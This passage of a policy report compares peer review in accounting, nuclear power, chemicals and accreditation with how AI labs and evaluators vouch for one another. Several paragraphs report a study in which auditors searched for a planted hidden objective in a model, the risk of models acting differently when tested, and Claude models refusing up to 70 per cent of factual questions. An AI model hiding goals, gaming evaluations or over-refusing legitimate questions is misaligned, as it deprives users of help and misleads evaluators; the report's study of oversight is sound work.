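Congress did not change the system for auditors of private companies, who still review one another. The AICPA's Peer Review Board sets the rules, and state societies of accountants administer most of the reviews. Most states require a review, normally every three years, as a condition of a firm's licence to do audits. The state boards that issue these licences have some oversight of the programme. The grades are now "pass", "pass with deficiencies" and "fail". Firms can still choose their own reviewers, subject to approval.

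The case for a central inspector is weaker here because a bank that lends to a private company can ask for more information or refuse the loan, whereas a small shareholder in a listed company can do little except sell. But some people who depend on these audits have no such power, including workers whose employers run their pension plans.

In 2015 the US Department of Labor examined 400 audits of employee benefit plans and found major deficiencies in 39 per cent of them. Firms that audited only one or two plans a year had deficiencies in about three-quarters of their audits, a far higher rate than specialists. Many of the firms had passed peer review. A reviewer who samples a firm's work may never look at its only pension audit, or may know too little about pensions to spot the problems. The AICPA responded by having specialists re-examine a sample of audits that peer reviewers had already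 checked.

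## Nuclear power: operators inspecting one another

Nuclear power is the strongest case for letting an industry inspect itself. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and every American nuclear operator faced the public reaction, including those with no connection to the plant. Later that year the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country. It borrows many of its inspectors from other operators. INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

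The closest AI equivalent of INPO would be a body through which labs inspect one another, but evaluators could lend staff to review each other's work in the same way.

### How INPO reviews a plant

INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO's 22 members include every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Their chief executives sit on its board, and their dues supply most of its annual budget of about $110 million.

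It has about 305 permanent employees and about 70 others, mostly on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The borrowed staff bring recent experience of running a plant, and they go home knowing how other plants handle the same problems.

A full review team usually has 18 to 25 members. They examine operations, maintenance, radiation protection, training and management, and watch control room crews deal with simulated emergencies. INPO compares their findings with standards it writes with the industry, which often go beyond what federal rules require. Each plant has a full review about every four years, with a visit by a smaller team in between. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and explains the result to the operator's chief executive in person.

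The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, organises similar reviews internationally. INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres, whose members include two Chinese companies.

### Private ratings with consequences

INPO and its members keep the reports confidential because INPO believes that plant staff speak frankly only if outsiders will not learn what they say. But an operator cannot hide a poor score from its peers. In a closed session at an annual conference, INPO shows the chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations is compulsory, Claims Journal (2010) reported. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going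 on at his company's two reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

The scores also affect what operators pay for insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, and the operators collectively own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), that receives INPO's evaluation reports. In slides for a talk at Stanford, James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates, numerical grades and pressure from the industry among the reasons INPO works. If a member ignores INPO's criticism, INPO can take the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

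INPO's system for training programmes is the closest to what accreditation means for AI evaluators. INPO staff and peers borrowed from other operators examine an operator's training, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit it. The board renews accreditation every six years and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC accepts accredited programmes as consistent with its own training rules, so it does fewer inspections. It sends observers to the board's meetings and to some of INPO's evaluations. If the board withdraws accreditation because of a serious safety problem, the NRC inspects the plant immediately.

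### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted its history in a confidential letter in January 1988, which the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's top two executives. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". At the meeting about the results, management was so defensive that Pate sent a special letter afterwards. In late 1986 the score improved slightly, to 4.

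On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. It had learned that month that operators had slept on duty and at times left the control room unattended (Stello 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The information came from engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. They had told the company's management first, without success. INPO had warned repeatedly about poor supervision, but it learned how widespread the sleeping was only after the shutdown.

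The company blamed the plant's operators, but INPO blamed the head office and told a committee of the company's board so in August 1987. In September INPO gave Peach Bottom another rating of 5. When INPO's team presented its findings the next month, Everett asked why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and INPO's reviewer found interviews describing paper-ball fights, video games and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

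Pate then wrote to the board committee, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have faced any consequences. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the other utilities that co-owned the plant, and the NRC's senior officials.

Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, and Everett retired in April, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, which attributes Everett's departure to INPO's criticism. By late April the new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, was telling the NRC that its shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988). The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. It had also imposed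 a $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, for which the co-owners were partly liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The shutdown cost far more than the fine, with a company spokesman putting the figure at $300 million.

INPO identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not fix it. Its letter had far more force because by then the plant was closed and losing money, and the NRC had rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. Still, the company's two top executives had kept their jobs for ten months after the shutdown order, and the first left within weeks of INPO's letter. INPO and the NRC probably achieved more together than either would have alone.

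### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that operators accepted such intrusive reviews because the industry's leaders understood, after Three Mile Island, that an accident at any plant would threaten them all. The public would lose confidence in nuclear power generally, and regulators would impose new restrictions on good and bad operators alike. A well-run company therefore had a selfish reason to find out what was happening at a badly run one and make it improve.

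American law requires reactor owners to share part of this loss. Each large reactor must have $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the participating reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 per cent. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. With 95 reactors taking part, the insurance and contributions can provide about $16.3 billion. But insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, so the threat to the industry's future was a bigger shared loss than the compensation.

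Operators also had little to gain from one another's accidents. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a troubled company's customers could not switch to its neighbour. Some operators now compete, but they still share safety information through INPO.

### Did it make reactors safer?

American plants have improved greatly since 1979. INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns are much rarer, that safety equipment is more reliable, and that radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near their lowest ever. The typical plant is available to produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output. But emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

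It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there is no group of American plants outside INPO for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island. NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits several causes, including the NRC, INPO and the utilities' own safety culture, in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Outside researchers cannot test whether INPO's scores predict accidents because the scores are secret. Rees's account is good evidence that INPO changed how operators behaved, but it cannot separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

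Peer review and government regulation can fail at the same time. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors suspected corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to close it. Senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. When workers checked the reactor in February 2002, they found that leaking fluid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor vessel's steel. INPO had been reviewing American plants for two decades by then. The next year it began special visits to look for this kind of leak.

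Critics think the NRC has relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. A regulator that leaves work to peer reviewers saves money, but it may gradually lose the expertise it needs to notice their mistakes.

### Responsible Care

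The chemical industry tried peer pressure with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning, and required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt them.

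The codes required companies to run certain programmes but did not specify how much they had to cut pollution. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care had 130 of these firms as members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they then estimated how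 much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

Expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, put on a common scale. Suppose a plant emits 120 units when 100 is normal for its size and branch. The next year it emits 110, but the normal figure has fallen to 80 because other plants have improved faster. The gap has grown from 20 to 30 even though the plant has cut its pollution.

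On this measure, members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test is demanding because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about concluding that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

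The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. Members might have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly, and they might have done better on things the study did not measure, such as accidents. Even so, companies with poor records could evidently join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

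The association later added outside checks. An industry representative said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a single management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. It later required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether certification reduced pollution. An auditor can also certify a well-run management system at a plant that still pollutes heavily.

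### Would one lab's accident hurt the others?

Shared losses alone do not make peers strict, since Bhopal hurt the whole chemical industry and its companies still did not hold one another to strict standards. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies shared a reputation, which their association could protect by improving public relations instead of reducing pollution. INPO has less room to do this because it does not lobby for nuclear power or promote it to the public.

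AI labs share a reputation too, but they also compete for the same customers. If a chatbot leaked a company's confidential files, that company and others might switch to a rival's model, in some cases by changing a few lines of code. The rival would gain from the accident. If a model instead helped someone cause mass deaths, governments might restrict every lab that had a similar model, and the rival could lose far more than it gained from any new customers.

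Suppose a lab expects to win $2 billion of business after a rival's accident, but would lose $10 billion if the accident led to new restrictions. If the chance of restrictions is 10 per cent, the lab gains $1 billion on average, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it loses $3 billion. These figures are invented, but they show why labs might cooperate seriously on preventing catastrophes and still be pleased by one another's smaller failures. Labs have the least reason to help rivals fix these smaller failures, even though many of them could be early signs of a larger one.

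A government could spread the losses more evenly by copying the nuclear liability system and requiring every frontier lab to contribute when one caused very expensive harm. Labs would then have a financial reason to inspect one another. But with only a handful of labs, each would have to accept a very large share for the fund to cover a catastrophe. A careless lab would also pay only part of the cost of its own accident, so the scheme would work only if the other labs could see what it was doing and make it stop.

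AI evaluators have similarly mixed motives. A scandal at one evaluator might discredit them all, or it might send that evaluator's clients to its rivals, as happened when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed.

### Membership, sanctions and the regulator

Small groups can more easily notice a member that isn't doing its part. The leading AI labs would form a smaller group than either INPO, which has 22 members, or Responsible Care, which had about 180. But INPO knows exactly which companies should belong, because a company cannot run a reactor without a licence. A new AI lab could become important before anyone had asked it to join, and a lab that refused could keep operating unless customers or governments required membership.

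Borrowing inspectors from one another would be a bigger problem for AI labs than for nuclear operators. An engineer from another utility can study a plant's maintenance without learning how to take its customers, but a researcher from a rival lab might learn how to train a better model. Labs could instead borrow people from independent evaluators, or let rivals review safety procedures without seeing training methods. But inspectors who cannot see how a model was trained may miss the cause of a problem.

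WANO shows that American and Chinese companies can belong to the same review system even when their governments are rivals. However, INPO reports that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it shares with WANO, and AI labs could expect at least as much difficulty sharing.

Responsible Care's members faced little penalty for performing badly. Antitrust law can stop competitors from agreeing to penalize one another, so an AI scheme might need a government's permission to impose penalties, or an outside body to impose them. If insurance were compulsory and insurers could see the ratings, they could impose some of the penalties, as they do for INPO.

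INPO is backed by a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. King and Lenox borrow Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and report that INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC. An equivalent regulator for AI would need the power to stop a lab from training or releasing a model, and enough expertise to judge for itself whether the peers were right. Labs would have little reason to fear a regulator that depended entirely on them for information.

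### What secret ratings cost

Secrecy helps INPO because people may hide mistakes from an inspector who will publish them. But it also kept people living near Peach Bottom from knowing that INPO had given the plant its worst rating after the inspection of December 1985. They did get some warning in 1986, when the NRC publicly criticised and fined the company. After Pate's letter came out in 1988, Pennsylvania's governor, Robert Casey, wrote to the NRC that the incidents the company had previously admitted were not the worst (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania). That September his administration ordered the company and INPO to release their files. The company appealed, and the state did not get an agreement on access to confidential material until February 1989.

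Secret ratings would harm the public more in AI than in nuclear power. People who live near a reactor can't easily choose another one, but hospitals, companies and ordinary users can choose another model if they know that a lab has a poor rating. Secrecy would remove this pressure on labs, which does not depend on their willingness to criticise one another. Researchers would also be unable to check whether the reviewers' judgements were any good.

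A compromise would be to publish each lab's overall rating, with the reasons in general terms, and keep interviews and technical details confidential. The regulator and insurers would see the full report. Reviewers might then give more lenient ratings, knowing that a bad one could cost a lab billions of dollars, so someone outside the group would have to re-examine a sample of their work.

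## National accreditation bodies and the peers who check them

INPO's accrediting board serves a single industry. Most other industries rely on a general accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, which might assess both a hospital laboratory and a company that inspects lifts. Each is a central body in its own country, but these accreditors inspect one another, with no higher authority to accredit them.

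### How a laboratory earns accreditation

A laboratory that wants accreditation for measuring lead in drinking water would apply for that test alone, by a named method and over a stated range of concentrations. The accreditation would not cover testing for bacteria or measuring lead in paint.

The accreditor starts by comparing the laboratory's documents with ISO/IEC 17025, a standard published by ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. The laboratory has to show that it has competent staff, uses a method that works and knows how uncertain each result is. An unbroken chain of calibrations has to link its instruments to recognised measurement standards. The laboratory also has to deal with threats to its impartiality, such as a parent company that sells water filters.

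Assessors then visit the laboratory. The technical assessors are often practising specialists from other laboratories, so a central accreditor still relies on peers for much of its expertise. They watch an analyst test a sample from start to finish. They also pick an old report and try to trace its result back to the instrument's raw readings. The laboratory must correct any serious faults they find.

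It also takes part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends portions of the same water to many laboratories and compares their answers. The usual score is:

z = (reported value − accepted value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

If the accepted value is 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, the allowed standard deviation is 0.5 and the laboratory reports 11.2, its score is 2.4. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score above 3 or below −3 requires action, and any other score is a warning. Advogato's members and the accounting profession's peer reviewers had no comparable check, because nobody could give them a problem with a known answer.

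People who took no part in the assessment decide whether to grant accreditation. The accreditor then normally visits the laboratory at least every two years and fully reassesses it at least every five. If the laboratory's work deteriorates, the accreditor can narrow, suspend or withdraw its accreditation, and customers who need accredited results then have to use another laboratory.

Different standards apply to different kinds of work:

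| Standard | Who has to meet it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Competent assessors, regular reassessment, and no testing, certification or consultancy of their own |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Valid methods, calibrated instruments and known uncertainty |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Sound professional judgement, and a declared degree of independence |
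| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competent auditors and continuing surveillance of clients |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluation against stated requirements, with a separate person making the decision |

The inspection standard is the closest to much of what AI evaluators do, because an inspector often has to judge whether something is safe, not just measure it. Its 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies into three types. Type A bodies have no part in designing, making, supplying or using what they inspect. Type B bodies inspect only for their own parent organisation. Type C bodies may have ties to what they inspect and still work for outsiders, if they have safeguards. Accenture has a large business built around Claude, so it could hardly be a Type A inspector of Anthropic. With a label like Type C, relying parties would at least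 know that the inspector may have such ties and must have safeguards.

### One accreditor per country, or several

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, though a small country can use a neighbour's. The body must operate on a not-for-profit basis and exercise public authority, even if it is legally a private company. It may not offer testing, certification or consultancy, or own shares in an organisation that does. It may not compete with other national accreditors, so a laboratory normally has to apply in its own country. Applicants can appeal against its decisions.

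ANAB, the International Accreditation Service and A2LA compete to accredit American laboratories, and the federal government also runs an accreditation programme. A laboratory that finds one accreditor too strict or too slow can try another, and this competition may improve service or lower standards. Competing accreditors can still belong to the same international arrangement. ANAB, in *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, and the International Accreditation Service, in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies and Builds Worldwide Trust* (2026), both welcome the new global association that now runs the arrangement.

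### A web at the top

When a German importer receives a test report from a Spanish laboratory, German authorities accept the laboratory because Spain's accreditor, ENAC, has accredited it. They accept ENAC because other accreditors have examined it. In Ueli Maurer's terms, these peers are making a recommendation, since they vouch for ENAC's judgement of laboratories rather than for the laboratory's results.

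Peers evaluate an accreditor much as the accreditor assesses a laboratory. A team of experienced assessors from several other countries reads the accreditor's files, interviews its staff, and observes its assessors at work during a laboratory visit. The accreditor has to answer the team's findings, and a committee of accreditors that have already passed evaluation decides whether to admit it or let it stay. A full evaluation normally takes place every four years.

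Regional associations organise most peer evaluations of national accreditation bodies. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) does this in Europe, and APAC does it in the Asia-Pacific region. APAC is the largest of these associations, according to its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. Peers at world level evaluate the regional associations in turn.

Until recently there were two world associations, ILAC for the accreditors of laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF for the accreditors of certifiers. Most accreditors do both kinds of work and had to belong to both. In October 2019 the associations decided to merge, and five years later they legally established their successor, according to ENAC. The successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, admitted 156 accreditation bodies in 2025 and took over on 1 January 2026. UKAS's *Celebrating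 the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The new body is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand (Global ACI, 2026). It runs a single recognition arrangement for testing, inspection and certification.

The merger created a central association, Global ACI, which does not accredit laboratories itself. Its authority over national accreditation bodies comes from the judgement of their peers.

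### Why governments accept peer judgement here

Several differences help explain why Congress lost confidence in peer review in American accounting, while European governments have written peer evaluation into law.

European accreditors have little to gain by treating one another unfairly. Spain's accreditor, ENAC, cannot win customers from its German counterpart, DAkkS, by failing it in a review. ENAC also has some reason not to be lenient, because German certificates are accepted in Spain. If a weak accreditor lets unsafe goods through, some of them will be sold in neighbouring countries. The accreditor under review also does not choose its reviewer, whereas American audit firms could choose a friendly one.

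Under the European Union's rules, national authorities must accept certificates from accreditors that have passed peer evaluation. If an accreditor has not passed for some type of work, laboratories in its country may apply abroad for that work, so it no longer has those customers to itself. EA must publish the outcome of each evaluation and send it to every member state and the European Commission, the EU's executive. Governments must also monitor their own accreditors, and the Commission oversees the whole system. Industry and consumer groups can help supervise the peer evaluation system but cannot take part in individual evaluations.

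Finally, the network is small and stable. A European accreditor must be appointed by its government, which rules out the fake members that Advogato had to resist. Governments decide who the peers are and what effect a favourable judgement has, so the peers at the top of this hierarchy are much less free than PGP's users were.

Accreditors still have a reason to go easy on each other, since one that writes a harsh report this year will be evaluated itself later. Suspending a national body can also embarrass a government. And because all the accreditors work to the same standards, they can share the same blind spots, much as three PGP signers can all rely on the same forged passport. A European Commission report on the years 2013 to 2017, reproduced by EU Monitor, concluded that the European system had added value for trade. But the Commission oversees the system and can help pay for it, so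 it is not a disinterested judge.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known European failure involved a certifier, not a laboratory. Around 300,000 women worldwide received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. For years, PIP filled many of them with a cheap silicone gel that it mixed itself and that was not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. An expert group for the English health service later found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence that the gel caused cancer.

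PIP could sell its implants across Europe because TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company that PIP chose and paid, had approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, meaning that a national authority had designated it to carry out assessments required by EU law and had notified the Commission and other member states of this.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU's Court of Justice. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before the auditors arrived. The auditors never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

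Much earlier, after inspecting PIP's factory in 2000, the US Food and Drug Administration had sent the company a warning letter about how it made its saline-filled implants. The letter did not concern the silicone fraud, but it was public and gave a certifier reason to examine the company more closely.

The Court of Justice ruled in Schmitt's case in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left the question of compensation to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 French appeal courts found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, had already received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

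If the law did not require surprise visits, a review of TÜV Rheinland's files could have found everything in order. More peers checking the same files would not have helped. A developer could similarly deceive an AI evaluator if it knew when the evaluator was coming and chose which model to show. The evaluator would need some way to confirm that it was testing the model that customers used.

Europe tightened the rules in two stages. In 2013 the Commission recommended that certifiers, known as notified bodies, make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least every third year. It also required experts from other countries and from the Commission to join national authorities when they assessed a notified body, so peers could check the authorities' work. A 2017 regulation, which took effect for most medical devices in 2021, made surprise visits compulsory at least every five years and required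 notified bodies to test samples during them.

Notified bodies had to qualify again under the stricter rules, and too few did so in time to handle all the devices that needed new certificates. In 2023 the EU gave many manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. A field as small as frontier AI evaluation could face the same shortage much sooner.

### Certifying how a company manages AI

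The accreditation system has already begun to cover AI, starting with management systems. The standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC (2025) set out in standard 42006 what a certifier needs to audit organisations against 42001. The certifier must meet the ordinary requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and extra ones on conflicts of interest, technical competence and audit time. Accreditors and peer assessors can use the same document to judge the certifier. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) justifies the specific criteria for certifiers' staff on the grounds that this certification market is new.

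Anthropic, a frontier developer, went through this process before the new standard existed. In January 2025 it announced that Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, had certified its AI management system. ANAB had itself passed evaluation by its peers.

Schellman's certificate means that Anthropic has processes for identifying and managing risks, not that Claude is safe. PIP also had a certified quality system. A buyer who treats such a certificate as a judgment of the product is relying on a claim that nobody in the accreditation chain has made.

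### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses notified bodies for some AI systems it classes as high-risk. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain when a developer needs one in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work for DAkkS, so they know the system well but have a stake in it.

Developers can assess most high-risk systems themselves, including those for hiring, education and policing. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance or infer emotions, can require outside assessment, but a developer can usually avoid this by fully applying official European standards. AI that is a safety component in a product such as a medical device or a lift follows the procedure for that product, which may involve a notified body.

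A notified body usually proves its competence through accreditation. A government can designate a body without accreditation, but must then send the Commission and other member states evidence of the body's competence. EA recommends ISO/IEC 17065, the product certification standard, for bodies that assess biometric systems. Jacobs and colleagues show that some product laws lead to other standards, and that some procedures under those laws include no audit of the developer's quality system. Two notified bodies could therefore assess AI under the same Act after proving different kinds of competence.

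The system was not ready on time. Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and no body can become a notified body until those authorities exist, the head of an association of testing companies told Euronews (2025). The technical standards were late as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026:

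| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as biometrics, hiring and education |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies under product law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

Some assessors have prepared early. The testing company DEKRA is the first to be accredited to audit biometric AI under the Act, according to *EU's AI Watchdog* from BriefGlance.

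The 2026 regulation also lists the types of AI for which a body can seek designation. One code covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. A body competent to assess systems that sort images is therefore not automatically authorized to assess chatbots. But all generative AI shares one code, which is very broad compared with a scope such as testing for lead in drinking water.

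For some systems, the European Union has also changed who selects the assessor. If a company builds a high-risk biometric system on its own general-purpose model and needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the assignment immediately if it performs badly. The developer still pays for the assessment but, unlike PIP, cannot choose a lenient assessor.

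### Accrediting a tester before the tests are settled

Notified bodies assess AI systems for particular uses. Evaluators of frontier models ask broader questions, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or would deceive its developer. These evaluations would be much harder to accredit, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires valid methods and there is no agreement on which methods are valid for them.

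A laboratory can be accredited even if its methods are unsettled. It can use its own method if it shows that the method works, and some accreditors offer a "flexible scope" that lets a competent laboratory update its methods without reapplying each time. The difficulty is showing that a test of a frontier AI model works, because there is no reference model with a known chance of causing a catastrophe. A water laboratory, by contrast, can check its method on a sample with a known amount of lead.

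Researchers can make a partial substitute by planting a flaw in a model and asking evaluators to find it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams that did not know what the objective was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could query the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data, did not. An accreditor could run such exercises regularly as proficiency tests, though the result suggests that it would have to give every evaluator the same access to compare them fairly.

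Passing would still be weaker evidence than a good score for measuring lead. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, and a capable model may behave differently if it detects a test. With four participants, luck could also decide the ranking. These exercises could identify evaluators who miss obvious problems, but could not show that the others would catch subtle ones.

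The pace of change is another obstacle. Accreditors can leave two years between visits, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. An accreditor would need to visit when methods change, as well as on a regular schedule. The UK government blog post *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) warns against setting accreditation standards so high that they keep out new firms with better techniques. Standards that are too low would let careless firms use the accreditor's name, so the post recommends balancing robustness with flexibility.

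An accreditation body could accredit AI evaluators only for what its assessors can check today. Assessors could check whether an evaluator protects confidential information, manages conflicts of interest, keeps records that let someone else reconstruct a test, and states how uncertain its findings are. The body could also accredit an evaluator for particular tests that give repeatable results. It would have much less basis for certifying an evaluator's judgement that a model is safe to release, and the accreditation certificate should say so.

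The AI Office is already trying to grade this kind of competence. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring outside evaluators of the most powerful general-purpose models on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback along with some concerns, and notes that the Office may change its views as the field develops. Scores are easier to revise than a formal standard, but someone still has to judge the work behind them, and in such a small field that person may well come from a rival.

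## How AI labs and evaluators vouch for one another today

While officials work out how to grade evaluators of frontier models, the labs, evaluators and government institutes already vouch for one another less formally, though nobody planned these endorsements as a system. Some endorsements cover a single piece of work and others a whole organisation, and readers can easily confuse the two.

### Labs naming evaluators

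Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each new frontier model. When a developer names an outside evaluator in the report, it asserts that the evaluator had some access to the model and did some testing, but not that the evaluator's methods were sound or that the evaluator agrees with the developer's summary of the findings. Because the evaluator is testing the developer's own product, the developer could think well of the evaluator for being either skilled or lenient.

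Labs vouch more directly for the evaluators they embed. In October 2026 Anthropic published its criteria for these evaluators, which include understanding how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Evaluators should also hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face. But Anthropic decides for itself whether an evaluator meets its criteria, and it accepted Accenture despite the two companies' large joint business.

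OpenAI similarly vouched for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz criticised the terms of access but thought all four were good picks.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the safety of the other's publicly available models, after relaxing some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. However, the Claude models refused to answer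 up to 70 per cent of the questions on a test of factual accuracy, which limited their wrong answers but made them less useful.

Each company published findings that embarrassed the other, and Anthropic also praised a competitor's model. That counts in favour of peer review, and it fits the evidence from American accounting, where reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with. But the accounting profession did not let two firms review each other, and here each lab knew that the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason for restraint.

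The exercise was also narrower than an accreditor's work. Each lab tested the other's models but did not inspect its safety team, records or release decisions. A good result for o3 does not show whether OpenAI would competently evaluate someone else's model.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

The evaluators have their own association, the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*, and Bak-Coleman counts twelve members. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* lists the speakers for its launch in San Diego, including staff from METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, and AVERI, which works on AI auditing.

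On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in for a particular evaluation. METR's staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and the Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters.

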